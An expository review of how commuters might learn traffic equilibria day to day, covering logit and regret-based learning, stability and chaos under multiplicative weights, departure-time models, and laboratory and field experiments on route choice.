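Cominetti, Melo and Sorin (2010), in *A payoff-based learning procedure and its application to traffic games*, study that case for a finite number of drivers and parallel routes. Each driver has an estimate of the time on every route and picks one by the logit formula. In the evening, the driver changes only the estimate for the route taken:

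new estimate = (1 − g) × old estimate + g × today's time

The weight g shrinks from day to day, for example as 1/n on day n. Estimates for the other routes stay the same. A driver who always took the route with the best estimate might never find out that another estimate was too pessimistic. The logit formula prevents this by giving every route a positive probability of being chosen.

The estimates provably converge with probability one if drivers' choices are random enough. For n identical drivers, the proof requires s to exceed (n − 1)/2 times the largest delay that one extra car adds to a route. With 1,000 drivers in the running example, an extra car on A adds 0.02 minutes, so the proof applies only if s exceeds 9.99 minutes. With errors that large, only about 57% of drivers would take A, compared with 67% at user equilibrium.

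That requirement probably reflects the method of proof more than how traffic behaves. For identical drivers, Cominetti and colleagues also show that there is a single resting point, and that it attracts nearby states in the averaged version of the process, under a condition that does not tighten as the number of drivers grows. Here that condition would be s above 0.01 minutes. In their simulations the system went to that point from every starting state, but they could not prove that it always does. Under either condition, drivers end up at a Nash equilibrium of a modified game whose payoffs include a reward for randomness, rather than at the exact equilibrium. With 1,000 drivers, that modified equilibrium is practically the stochastic user equilibrium. Cominetti and colleagues do not claim that their learning rule is realistic.

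### Drivers with little regret

All these results assume a particular formula, but we can instead assume only that drivers do reasonably well, as measured by their regret. A driver's regret is the extra travel time accumulated so far compared with always taking the single route that is best in hindsight. In the three-day example, a driver who chose with the population's probabilities would have an expected travel time of 68.65 minutes over the first three days. Always taking A would take 65.51 minutes, so the regret is 3.1 minutes. It barely grows afterward, so the regret per day tends to zero.

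Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010), in *Routing Without Regret*, study what happens when every driver's regret per day tends to zero, whatever method each uses. This weak condition guarantees little in many games. Even in small two-player games, players who meet it can cycle and both do worse than at any equilibrium. But in congestion games with a continuum of drivers, it brings traffic close to user equilibrium on most days. Specifically, if travel times are scaled so that no single road takes longer than 1, then on all but a fraction ε of days, at most a fraction ε of drivers could save more than ε by switching routes, and ε shrinks towards zero over time.

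The exceptions are unavoidable because a driver can keep regret low and still try a bad route occasionally, and drivers who see only their own travel times have to try some bad routes. With the best algorithms that Blum and colleagues cite, halving the regret per day takes about four times as many days. If drivers see only their own travel times, the bound on the number of days also grows with the cube of the number of roads.

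The time needed depends on how steeply delays rise with traffic, and the authors prove that no analysis could remove this dependence. The dependence matters for the BPR formula, whose curve is eight times as steep at twice capacity as at capacity. Their result only partly overlaps with Sandholm's, because low-regret behaviour need not satisfy positive correlation.

### The daily pattern and its average

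Some convergence theorems are about the average over all days so far, which can settle while daily traffic keeps changing. Suppose the share of drivers on A alternates between 1/2 and 5/6. The average share is 2/3, which is the equilibrium value, and each route takes 23.33 minutes on average. But the routes differ by 5 minutes every day, with A slower when it carries 5/6 of drivers and B slower when A carries 1/2. The mean trip takes 24.17 minutes, 0.83 more than at equilibrium.

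Under multiplicative weights with a fixed η, the average share approaches equilibrium in the running example whether or not the daily share does. Each day the logarithm of the odds changes by η(20 − 30x). This change is always towards the equilibrium and never larger than 20η, so the logarithm stays within a fixed range. Its total change divided by the number of days therefore tends to zero, so the average of 20 − 30x also tends to zero and the average of x tends to 2/3. With curved travel-time functions, the routes' average times become equal by the same argument, but the average share can differ from the equilibrium share.

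Regret distinguishes the two kinds of convergence. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) proves, for two roads with linear delays, that the regret per day under this rule is proportional to the mean squared distance between the daily share and the equilibrium. The factor is 30 in the running example, so the alternating pattern has a regret of 30 × (1/6)² = 0.83 minutes per day, as above. If the regret were 0.1 minutes per day, the typical distance would be at most 6 percentage points. A modeller who reports a long-run average should therefore also report the regret or the day-to-day spread.

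Krichene and colleagues proved both kinds of convergence for general networks. If all drivers have vanishing regret, with later days counting for less, the weighted average of traffic patterns approaches the set of equilibria. The daily pattern itself converges under a stronger condition, which multiplicative weights meets if η shrinks to zero slowly enough that its sum over all days is infinite. Setting η to 1/n on day n satisfies this. With 1/n², the sum is finite, and drivers could stop adjusting before they reach equilibrium.

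Shrinking steps also stabilized a model in which Sun and Li used a language model to represent a whole class of identical drivers. Each day, the language model receives a description of the drivers' trips and names the routes they would like to use more. A fixed formula then raises the probabilities of those routes by a shrinking step. On three test networks, traffic quickly came close to user equilibrium. When the language models made the whole decision themselves, traffic stayed unstable.

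### Averaging or adding up past travel times

Drivers in Horowitz's model and in the cumulative logit model of Li and colleagues choose routes by the logit formula with the same s, so they are equally imprecise and sometimes take the route they value less. But the averaging drivers in Horowitz's model settle at the stochastic user equilibrium, while the accumulating drivers in the cumulative logit model reach the exact user equilibrium.

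The difference between the rules shows up once traffic settles. A weighted average of past time differences stops changing only when it equals today's difference, so v = D. The two routes can't then take the same time, because v would be zero and the logit formula would split traffic evenly, which would make A 5 minutes faster. A keeps more than half of the drivers only if it stays faster every day. With s = 10, it settles at 57% of traffic and remains 2.9 minutes faster than B.

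A running total stops changing only when D = 0, and it can have any value at that point. With c = 1 and s = 10, it settles at v = −6.93 minutes, the total time that A saved over B while traffic was adjusting. That lasting preference is just large enough to make two thirds of the drivers choose A, although A is no longer faster. The three-day table already shows this process, because cumulative logit is multiplicative weights with η = c/s. This equivalence follows from a formula of Krichene and colleagues, in which the probabilities depend only on the starting point and the accumulated times.

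Adding up also lets drivers abandon a bad route completely, whereas averaging keeps some traffic on every route as long as s is positive. Li and colleagues give an example with three parallel roads, where at equilibrium two thirds of the drivers take the first, one third take the second and none take the third. The third road would be slightly slower than the others every day, so its accumulated disadvantage grows without limit and its share of drivers goes to zero. Starting from equal valuations, their simulation came very close to this split within 12 days.

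They proved that the model reaches user equilibrium from any starting valuations, provided that delays do not fall as traffic rises and are not too asymmetric. The proof also requires the weight c either to shrink towards zero with an infinite sum or to stay constant below a limit η, which is 0.025 in the running example. Staying below this limit is sufficient but not necessary, since the three-day run used a weight of 0.1 and still approached equilibrium.

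Making the averaging drivers more precise would not achieve the same thing. As s gets smaller, their stochastic equilibrium moves towards the user equilibrium, but Li and colleagues, citing earlier work by Watling and Hazelton, note that the largest weight m for which the process converges shrinks to zero.

Perfect memory is less plausible after a temporary disruption. Suppose roadworks make A 10 minutes slower than B for 20 days. With c = 1 and s = 10, drivers would add 200 minutes to their valuation of A. For nine days after the roadworks ended, less than 4% of traffic would use A, although it would be about 19 or 20 minutes faster. Under averaging, v could not have risen above 10 minutes, and over a quarter of drivers would return to A on the first day. The two rules also predict different shares on A at the same s. A lasting time difference between two well-used routes would be evidence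 for averaging, although a preference for one of the routes could also produce it.

### Patient drivers

The drivers in all these models follow a formula without considering what a trip could teach them. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, model travellers who take this into account. Each traveller starts with beliefs about the delays on every road, sees only the delays on their own trips, and updates the beliefs by Bayes' rule. They choose routes to minimise expected travel time over their remaining trips, giving later trips less weight. Trying an unfamiliar road may lengthen today's trip but improve later choices. In every period some travellers leave the network, and inexperienced ones replace them.

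Fudenberg and He study steady states, in which travellers learn about the traffic that their own choices produce. They prove that steady-state traffic approaches user equilibrium as travellers become more patient and longer-lived. Unlike earlier theorems for related models, theirs does not require lifetimes to grow faster than patience.

Delays depend on traffic, and traffic depends on how patient the travellers are, so delays could become harder to learn as patience increases. The proof therefore bounds regret for all possible delays at once, instead of showing only that a patient traveller eventually does well for any given set of delays. It assumes that travellers' initial beliefs rule out no delay pattern, and that their beliefs about different roads do not depend too strongly on one another.

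Fudenberg and He illustrate the role of patience with two routes. Route A causes a delay of 1 with a probability equal to the share of traffic on it, and no delay otherwise. Route B always causes a delay of 1/2, so the user equilibrium is an even split. New travellers are pessimistic and expect A to cause a delay three times out of four. The weight a traveller puts on the next trip relative to this one is β, which accounts for the chance that they won't be there to make it. If β is below 1/3, nobody finds A worth trying, so everyone stays on B even though A would have no delay. As β approaches 1, travellers are willing to test A, and the steady state approaches the even split.

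Logit drivers with a fixed s keep choosing slower routes at the same rate however much they have learned, whereas for a patient traveller in this model, the time lost to experimenting becomes small relative to a long series of trips. Commuters who make hundreds of trips a year might well be patient enough, but the theorem doesn't specify what value of β would suffice for a particular network. It also describes only the steady state, so it doesn't show whether a population starting elsewhere would reach it, or how many days that would take.

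## Testing whether daily learning settles or oscillates

Drivers who update their routes once a day can overshoot the equilibrium if too many switch at once. Palaiopanos and colleagues describe such drivers as having the right goal but pursuing it so aggressively that they cancel each other's gains. Traffic settles if each overshoot is smaller than the error it corrected. When drivers learn by multiplicative weights, a short calculation shows whether this condition holds.

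### The slope test

With two routes whose travel times rise linearly with traffic, multiplicative weights turns today's share x into tomorrow's share f(x):

f(x) = x / (x + (1 − x)exp(a(x − b)))

Here b is the equilibrium share on A, and a measures how strongly drivers respond to deviations from it. In the running example, A's time minus B's is 30x − 20 = 30(x − 2/3), so a = 30η and b = 2/3. Now suppose the share is close to equilibrium, at b + d for some small d.

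1. The logarithm of the odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), has slope 1/(b(1 − b)) at equilibrium. It is therefore about d/(b(1 − b)) above its equilibrium value.
2. The daily update subtracts ad from it.
3. Converting back to shares multiplies the result by b(1 − b), so tomorrow's deviation is d(1 − ab(1 − b)).

The factor 1 − ab(1 − b) is the slope of f at equilibrium. If the slope is between 0 and 1, traffic approaches equilibrium from one side. If it is between −1 and 0, traffic overshoots equilibrium each day, but by less each time. If it is below −1, the deviations grow. The equilibrium is therefore stable when ab(1 − b) is below 2.

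In the running example the slope is 1 − 20η/3, which reaches −1 at the limit of η = 0.3 per minute. At that value, a 5-minute advantage for A would turn an even split into 82% on A the next day. At η = 0.1 the slope is 1/3, which is why the deviation shrank to roughly a third each day in the three-day example. At η = 0.4, above the limit, the slope is −1.67.

| Day | Share on A, η = 0.1 | Share on A, η = 0.4 | Time on A, η = 0.4 | Time on B, η = 0.4 | Mean time, η = 0.4 |
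|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.881 | 27.6 | 21.2 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 0.653 | 0.361 | 17.2 | 26.4 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 0.662 | 0.957 | 29.1 | 20.4 | 28.8 |
| 5 | 0.665 | 0.405 | 18.1 | 26.0 | 22.8 |
| 6 | 0.666 | 0.940 | 28.8 | 20.6 | 28.3 |

The drivers with η = 0.4 end up in a two-day cycle, with 38% of traffic on A one day and 95% the next. Their mean trip takes 25.7 minutes, compared with 23.3 at equilibrium.

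The slope describes only small deviations from equilibrium, but for this rule it also determines whether large ones die out. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022) proved in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* that if the equilibrium attracts nearby traffic patterns, it attracts every pattern in which both routes carry some traffic. Because b(1 − b) is never more than 1/4, all such patterns settle to equilibrium when a is below 8, whatever the equilibrium split.

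When travel time rises nonlinearly with traffic, a becomes η times the slope of the time difference at equilibrium, in minutes per unit of share, and the test applies only near the equilibrium. A steeper slope lowers the largest η at which drivers' choices settle, so drivers who settle on a quiet road may oscillate on one near capacity.

### Cycles and chaos beyond the limit

In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski, Misiurewicz and Piliouras worked out what happens past the limit. If the equilibrium is an even split, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle once *a* exceeds 8. As *a* grows, the cycle widens until nearly all drivers take one road one day and the other the next. If the equilibrium split is uneven, chaos appears once *a* is large enough.

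Chotibut and colleagues use chaos in the sense defined by the mathematicians Li and Yorke. In an uncountable set of starting points, the traffic patterns from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then move apart. There are also cycles of every length. They also label each day by whether route A is overused, route B is overused or traffic is near equilibrium. In the chaotic regime, the number of possible label sequences grows exponentially with the number of days.

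In the running example with η = 0.5, if traffic starts evenly split, A's share over the next nine days is 92%, 20%, 99.6%, 65%, 70%, 60%, 81%, 33% and 99%, with no visible pattern. If A starts with 51% instead of 50%, its share stays within a percentage point of the first run's from day 2 to day 5, but on day 15 A carries 65% in one run and 47% in the other.

A larger step can make traffic look more regular again. At η = 0.7, traffic that starts evenly split settles within a week into a three-day cycle, with 99.995%, 95.3% and 4.7% of it on A. Li and Yorke proved that a continuous map of an interval with a three-step cycle is also chaotic in their sense, so chaos and an orderly cycle coexist here. A proof of chaos therefore doesn't mean that traffic will be erratic from a typical starting point.

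In all these cases the long-run average share on A is still 2/3, as the rule requires, but the average trip is longer than at equilibrium. In the three-day cycle the average trip takes 29.1 minutes, close to the 30 minutes it would take if everybody always used the same road.

Chotibut and colleagues mostly study roads without a fixed travel time, where the equilibrium is also the system optimum and the price of anarchy is exactly 1. Even there, two identical roads with enough traffic can have an average travel time arbitrarily close to twice the optimum. The price of anarchy only compares equilibria with the optimum, so it doesn't limit the delay when drivers never reach equilibrium. The chaos result extends to any number of parallel roads, except when there are just two and they are identical, and to a finite number of drivers if they all start with the same probabilities.

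### More traffic with the same drivers

The quantity a grows with total demand as well as with η. When twice as many cars use the same roads, a shift of one percentage point moves twice as many cars and changes travel times twice as much. Any learning step, however small, therefore stops leading to equilibrium once demand exceeds a certain level. Chotibut and colleagues call this level the carrying capacity.

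If demand doubled in the running example, A would take 10 + 40x minutes and B would take 20 + 20(1 − x). The equilibrium would be an even split at 30 minutes, and the limit on η would fall from 0.3 to 0.13. Drivers with η = 0.2 settle at today's demand, but at double demand the share on A would swing between 7% and 93%, and the mean trip would take 41 minutes. For drivers with η = 0.1, the carrying capacity (the highest demand at which they still settle) is about 2.7 times today's demand.

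A model that converges when calibrated on a quiet network may not converge when used to forecast next decade's heavier traffic. Calculating the equilibrium won't reveal this problem, because the calculation contains no learning step.

### Other learning rules

*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extends the analysis to a wide family of learning rules. Each day, drivers choose the probabilities that minimise their accumulated past travel times plus a penalty that discourages extreme choices. If the penalty is the negative entropy of the probabilities, the rule is multiplicative weights. For every smooth penalty studied, large enough demand makes an equilibrium with an uneven split between routes unstable and traffic chaotic, although each route's average share of drivers over time still equals its equilibrium share.

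For these other rules, passing the slope test is weaker evidence that traffic will settle. With one penalty and an equilibrium share of 0.61, Bielawski and colleagues found that traffic converges from some starting points and becomes chaotic from others. A modeller who uses such a rule should run it from several starting points, including some far from equilibrium.

The 2022 analysis covers drivers who forget, discounting the accumulated time difference by a fraction σ each day before adding that day's difference. Horowitz's weighted average is this rule with σ = m and η = m/s. The slope at the resting point x̄, which is now a stochastic user equilibrium, becomes 1 − σ − ax̄(1 − x̄). In the running example with s = 5, traffic settles if drivers put less than about 82% of the weight on today's times. With s = 1, they choose more precisely, and the limit falls to about 25%.

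Forgetting thus lowers the limit for stability, but it can make the resulting oscillations simpler. In simulations by Bielawski and colleagues with an equilibrium share of 0.4, learning without forgetting can become chaotic. At σ = 0.25, chaos begins only at much stronger reactions, and at σ = 0.5, the worst outcome is a two-day cycle. By their formula, strong reactions in the running example lead to a two-day cycle rather than chaos if σ is above 1/2.

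### Would real drivers react so strongly?

Many commuters take the same road from habit. To include them, suppose a fraction r of drivers reconsider their route each day, using the updated probability f(x), and the others repeat yesterday's choice. The slope becomes 1 − r·ab(1 − b). At η = 0.4, the equilibrium is then stable if r is below 0.75, meaning that more than a quarter of drivers repeat their choice each day.

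Drivers may also react less to each new day as they gain experience. If η is 0.4/√n on day n, it falls below the limit on day 2. Chotibut and colleagues argue that a continually shrinking η is an artificial model of people, since they would eventually almost stop learning. They think it more plausible that η never falls below some minimum, which is the fixed value they use in their model.

They also argue that standard guarantees for shrinking steps can take too long to be useful. These guarantees limit regret in proportion to the longest possible travel time, which in a large city would be the time a trip takes if everybody uses the same road. They estimate that a bound that large could take hundreds of years to become useful in New York. The weakness of the guarantee doesn't imply that traffic would actually oscillate for that long.

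Their last reply is that growing demand can cancel the effect of a shrinking step, because a depends on the product of the two. With a step of 1/√n, traffic that starts in the chaotic regime stays there forever if demand grows in proportion to √n. They call this growth slow, but it doubles traffic between day 100 and day 400. Few road networks could sustain such growth for long, so this argument is weaker for commuting than their case for a minimum step. *Chaos Persists In Large-scale Multi-agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* reports that chaos also persists in large congestion games when the learning rates adapt during play.

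Evidence on step size is indirect. Bielawski and colleagues cite laboratory studies of other games, which often estimate strong reactions. Those estimates are in units of each game's payoffs, so they don't translate directly into a value of η per minute of driving.

### A minority that learns fast

So far every driver has used the same step, but automated cars with fresh data on every road might react much more strongly than human drivers. Suppose group i makes up a share μᵢ of traffic, learns with step ηᵢ and sends a fraction xᵢ of its cars to A. All groups see the same travel times, and the time difference depends only on the total share on A, X = Σ μᵢxᵢ.

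If X is above 2/3 by a small amount d, A is 30d minutes slower than B. Group i then lowers its own share on A by about ηᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ) · 30d. Adding up the groups gives tomorrow's deviation:

d′ = d(1 − 30 Σ μᵢηᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ))

If every group starts close to the equilibrium split, each xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) is about 2/9. The slope is then 1 − (20/3)η̄, where η̄ = Σ μᵢηᵢ is the share-weighted mean step. This is the earlier formula with η̄ in place of η, so the limit on η̄ is also 0.3.

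Suppose 80% of cars have human drivers with η = 0.1 and 20% are automated with η = 1.2. The mean step is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.32, so the equilibrium is unstable. Without the automated cars, it would be stable by a wide margin. With these step sizes, the equilibrium becomes unstable when the automated share α exceeds about 18%.

The resulting oscillation is small. Solving for the two-day cycle gives 61% of traffic on A one day and 72% the next. The share of automated cars on A alternates between 46% and 85%, while the share of humans alternates only between 65% and 69%. The average trip lengthens by 0.09 minutes for traffic as a whole, 0.03 for humans and 0.31 for automated cars. Automated cars are delayed most because they learn fast and crowd onto each road on the day it is slow. This oscillation is unintended, but a fleet operator could also cause one deliberately.

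These figures are derived from the model, not observed in traffic, and they depend on the starting split. Suppose the automated cars start with 95% on A and the humans with about 60%, so that the total share on A is still 2/3. The term xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) for the automated cars is then only about 0.05. Cars that strongly favour one road shift less traffic when they update their odds, so the same steps leave the equilibrium stable.

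The map comes from Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*. They proved that traffic converges if all groups learn slowly enough, and becomes chaotic if all learn fast enough and the equilibrium split is uneven. With several groups there are infinitely many equilibria, which have the same total share on A but divide it differently among the groups. The starting point and the learning steps determine which of these equilibria traffic can reach.

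Their average result holds for the whole population, where the long-run average of X equals the equilibrium share, but each group's average can differ from its own equilibrium share. In one simulation, 999 groups with different steps and starting points were still chaotic after 20,000 rounds, though the two routes' average costs became nearly equal within weeks. Whenever traffic failed to settle, the population's average cost was higher than at equilibrium. In their two-group simulations, though, some chaotic patterns had lower average costs than regular cycles.

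Chotibut and colleagues had earlier suggested taxis and ordinary cars as an example of two groups that learn at different rates. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) also models two such groups, on both a stylised and a real network, to study how equal their outcomes are.

### Choosing when to leave

Commuters choose a departure time as well as a route, and smaller daily adjustments may not help departure times settle. In the standard model, which William Vickrey proposed in 1969, travellers pass through one bottleneck of fixed capacity. Each traveller's cost is the time spent queueing, plus a penalty for each minute early or a different penalty for each minute late. At equilibrium, nobody can lower this cost by leaving at another time.

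*Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity* (Bar-Gera, Boyles and Ravner, 2026) reviews two decades of mostly negative results on whether travellers would learn this equilibrium. In de Palma's 2000 simulations, several plausible learning rules oscillated. Iryo proved in 2019 that the replicator dynamics is unstable in this model even when travellers adjust continuously. Continuous adjustment removes the overshoot in route choice, so the instability here must have a different cause.

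In Vickrey's model all travellers are alike, and at equilibrium each is indifferent among all the departure times in use. Bar-Gera and colleagues suspected that this indifference caused the trouble. They gave travellers different penalties for arriving early and late, so that those who minded being early most minded being late least. There is then exactly one equilibrium, in which travellers leave in a fixed order and each has a single best departure time. This should make the equilibrium more robust.

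They proved that daily learning does not bring travellers back to equilibrium under any rule that keeps them in the same order and shifts each departure in the direction that would have lowered that person's travel cost the day before. Suppose a small disturbance lengthens the queue, and the extra delay is greatest for people who arrive at 8:30. Someone who arrives just before 8:30 sees that the extra delay increases with later arrival, and leaves home earlier to avoid it. But the order stays the same and the bottleneck lets cars through at a fixed rate, so this person still arrives at the same time and queues for longer. The extra delay just before 8:30 therefore does not shrink, and neither does its maximum. The argument holds for disturbances of any size.

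The proof does not cover rules that change the order of departure, or populations in which the two penalties vary independently. Some other rules converge in simulations, including one that Jin published in 2021, in which identical travellers compare only neighbouring time slots. Models with travellers who tolerate small losses can also settle, but sometimes far from the user equilibrium.

Several empirical studies cited by Bar-Gera and colleagues found that real traffic is fairly stable from day to day, once they accounted for the day of the week, the season and incidents. Bar-Gera and colleagues regard the mismatch between this stability and the bottleneck model as a puzzle. Differences between travellers, at least of the kind they studied, do not resolve it, so the likely source is the learning rules or some other feature of the model.

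## Checking the models against real drivers

Real drivers may not follow any of the learning rules described so far, so researchers have watched people choose routes repeatedly, mostly in laboratories. Four measurements show how close a group comes to equilibrium: the average split between the roads, how much that split varies from day to day, how often drivers switch roads, and how much time individuals lose. The average split can be close to equilibrium even when the other three measurements are far from it, as with the drivers in the earlier example who alternated between shares of 1/2 and 5/6.

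A useful baseline for the variation is a group in which everyone picks a road at random each day with the equilibrium probabilities. If n people each take a road with probability p, the number on it has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For 18 people and p = 1/3, that is 2. A group that has settled into fixed routes would have a standard deviation of zero, and one that keeps overshooting could have a standard deviation well above 2.

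### Two hundred rounds in Bonn

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, had groups of 18 subjects choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. Travel time was 6 + 2n on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n was the number of people on that road. Subjects, mostly law and economics students, earned 40 minus their travel time in each round. They knew that the main road was faster when both roads carried the same number of people, but they didn't know the formulas.

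At equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and 6 the side road, and every trip takes 30 units. Nobody gains by switching, because a thirteenth person on the main road would need 32 units and a seventh on the side road 33. The system optimum, with 11 people on the main road and 7 on the side road, reduces total travel time only from 540 units to 539, so the experiment is a weak test of whether people would cooperate. After each round, subjects in six sessions learned only their own travel time, while those in the other six also learned the time on the road they hadn't taken.

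The average number of drivers on the side road was 5.98 in the first six sessions and 6.06 in the others, compared with a prediction of 6. But in every session the number kept fluctuating to the end, with a standard deviation between 1.53 and 1.94.

Selten and colleagues conclude that fluctuation around the 12–6 split describes the data much better than a mixed equilibrium, in which each subject randomises every day. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each subject takes the main road with probability 0.682. This predicts an average of 5.72 people on the side road, which is too few, and a standard deviation of 1.98, which is higher than in any session. It also predicts 72% more road changes than they observed. If choices were independent, about 7.8 of the 18 people would change roads each round, but only 4 or 5 did.

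Traffic fluctuated slightly less when subjects saw the travel times on both roads. The mean standard deviation fell from 1.78 to 1.67, which was statistically significant, and the mean number of road changes per round fell from 4.82 to 4.27, which was only weakly significant. A likely reason is that subjects who saw only their own travel time had to take the other road now and then to learn how long it took.

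An earlier working paper, *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour* (Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues, 2003), reports mean earnings of 9.11 and 9.24 per round, compared with 10 at equilibrium. Trips were therefore 0.89 and 0.76 units longer than at equilibrium, or about 3%. Nearly all of this loss comes from fluctuations in k, the number of people on the side road. Total travel time is 756 − 66k + 5k², so each unit of variance in k adds 5 units to the total, or 5/18 per person. A standard deviation of 1.78 therefore adds 0.88 units per trip. In every session, subjects who changed roads more often tended to earn less.

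### Direct and contrary responders

Most learning rules assume that a slow trip makes a driver more likely to switch roads, which Selten and colleagues call the direct response. Some of their subjects tended to do the opposite, leaving a road after a fast trip, apparently because they expected others to crowd onto it. The researchers counted how often each subject stayed or switched after payoffs above and below 10, then combined the counts into a coefficient between −1 (always contrary) and +1 (always direct). They found that 44% of subjects were direct responders, with a coefficient above 0.5, and 14% were contrary responders, with a coefficient below −0.5. The other 42% fell in between.

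Contrary responders matter for stability because they reduce the overshoot. When the main road has been slow, they tend to stay on it or move onto it while direct responders leave. None of the six rules compared earlier includes contrary responders.

The two kinds of people may not have existed before the experiment. In a simulation, Selten and colleagues gave 18 identical players four strategies (main road, side road, direct and contrary) and made each strategy more likely the more it had earned. Chance differences in experience led the players to behave differently, and six summary statistics fell within the range seen in the real sessions. However, the researchers searched 12,100 combinations of starting values to find one that produced this match, so it shows little more than that this explanation is possible.

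### Other networks and larger samples

Qi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I*, repeated the exercise with 312 students at Tianjin University and eight sets of routes. Groups of 16, or 24 in one design, chose routes for 75 to 110 rounds and saw past travel times on all routes. The table compares the two-road designs with the Bonn sessions. Its last column gives the standard deviation expected if participants chose independently at random with the equilibrium probabilities.

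| Experiment | Travel times | Predicted number on one road | Observed mean | Daily standard deviation | If choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selten and colleagues, own time shown | 6 + 2n, 12 + 3n | 6 | 5.98 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| Selten and colleagues, both times shown | 6 + 2n, 12 + 3n | 6 | 6.06 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Qi and colleagues | 6 + 2n on both | 8 | 8.04 | 1.77 | 2.00 |
| Qi and colleagues | 5 + 2n, 12 + 3n | 11 | 10.92 | 1.71 | 1.85 |
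| Qi and colleagues | 10 + 4n, 24 + 6n | 11 | 10.90 | 1.52 | 1.85 |
| Qi and colleagues | 6 + 2n, 12 + 3n | 10.8 | 10.61 | 1.95 | 1.87 |
| Qi and colleagues | 12 + 4n, 24 + 6n | 10.8 | 10.59 | 1.88 | 1.87 |

Three designs had three routes, with similar results for the average flows. In the one with curved travel-time functions, the smallest route carried an average of 4.13 people, close to the predicted 4, but its average travel time was 78 units instead of the predicted 70. Most of that gap is because the curve bends upward, so a busy day adds more time than a quiet day saves. A forecast that puts only average flows into a BPR-type formula will therefore underestimate average travel times.

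Qi and colleagues also measured how the chance of leaving a road depends on the time difference. In the design with times of 5 + 2n and 12 + 3n, when both roads took equally long, about 19% of the people on the first road and 40% of those on the second switched. Perfectly rational drivers would all have stayed, and under a plain logit rule half of each group would have switched. Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to habit and to a preference for the larger road, perhaps because its travel time varies less. Part of the difference also follows from the group sizes. With 11 people on the first road and 5 on the second, the split holds only if equal numbers switch each way, about two here, and that is a larger fraction of the smaller group.

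The slope test from the previous section also works on these fitted curves. In this design, one extra person on the first road today leads to an expected deviation of −0.07 people tomorrow. Across the five two-road designs, the slope lies between −0.11 and 0.01, far from the limit of −1. On average, the groups corrected almost all of their errors in one round, so overshooting cannot explain why traffic kept fluctuating.

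Chance can explain this spread. If people switch independently at the fitted rates, the variance of tomorrow's number is 11 × 0.19 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 2.9, which gives a standard deviation of 1.7, the same as in the groups. For the other four designs, the same calculation comes within 9% of the observed value. Qi, Jia and colleagues built a full model on this idea in *Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments. Part II* (2023). They found that it reproduces the spread of traffic in their data and in one of the Bonn sessions. Their tests detected almost no differences between model and data, although some of the samples were small.

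Three pairs of designs differ only in that one design doubles all the travel times of the other. If people had a fixed learning step per minute, their sensitivity to a one-unit difference would be the same in both. Qi and colleagues' estimates of this sensitivity fall by 23% to 47% when times double. People seem to judge time differences partly in proportion to the length of the trip, so researchers can't simply apply a laboratory value of η to a longer commute.

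*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 people, recruited online and divided into twelve groups of 20. Each group chose between two identical roads for 40 rounds. The mean trip would have taken 60 minutes if the groups had split evenly, and 62.0 minutes if everyone had chosen by coin toss. The groups averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw the previous round's times, and 61.8 when they saw a tip naming the emptier road with a warning that others might follow it.

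These people's choices looked random at the group level but not individually. Some consistently chose the emptier road and others avoided it, and most kept the same tendency in both halves of a session. When asked how they usually reacted to yesterday's times, 35 of 118 said they took the road that had looked faster, and 62 said they took the other one because they expected people to switch. This contrary group is far larger than the one in Bonn, though self-reports and behaviour are different measures. The same people were slightly more likely to switch after a slow trip (45%) than after a fast one (39%).

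### Braess's paradox in the laboratory

In 2009, Rapoport and colleagues tested Braess's paradox with groups of 18 people over 40 rounds. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) describes the design and results. At first there were two routes, each costing 210 plus 10 for every person on it. At equilibrium nine people take each route and pay 300. The other version added a free bridge between the two roads whose cost rose with traffic, creating a third route that avoided both fixed costs of 210. At equilibrium everyone then takes the bridge and pays 360.

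Without the bridge, the two routes carried 9.02 and 8.98 people on average. With it, an average of 14.82 people took the bridge route, and 1.72 and 1.47 took the original two. At those averages a trip costs about 336, so adding the bridge made the group worse off, as the theory predicts, but by only a bit more than half the predicted amount. The averages cover all 40 rounds, including the early ones, when people were still learning.

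This is an easy test of equilibrium in one respect, because nobody had to guess what the others would do. The bridge route cost at least 30 less than either old route, whatever the rest of the group chose. Still, almost a fifth of choices were for the old routes. Some of these may have been attempts to cooperate, since everybody would have been better off if the whole group had ignored the bridge.

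### Students on their way to school in Singapore

Field evidence is scarcer because it requires following the same people for several days. *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) uses data from a national science project in which Singaporean students carried a sensor for up to four days. The sensor used nearby Wi-Fi hotspots to record their position every 13 seconds. Software then identified each student's trip from home to school and whether it was by car, bus or metro. The cleaned data cover 15,875 students, of whom 9,352 had at least two usable morning trips.

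About 65% of these students stuck to either private or public transport on all recorded mornings, and about 94% of those also kept the same route. Two trips counted as the same route if the area between their tracks was small compared with a narrow band drawn around each track. The students changed routes far less than the laboratory participants, roughly a quarter of whom changed roads every round. But more than half the students used public transport, which offers fewer routes, and a few days is a short time to observe a change.

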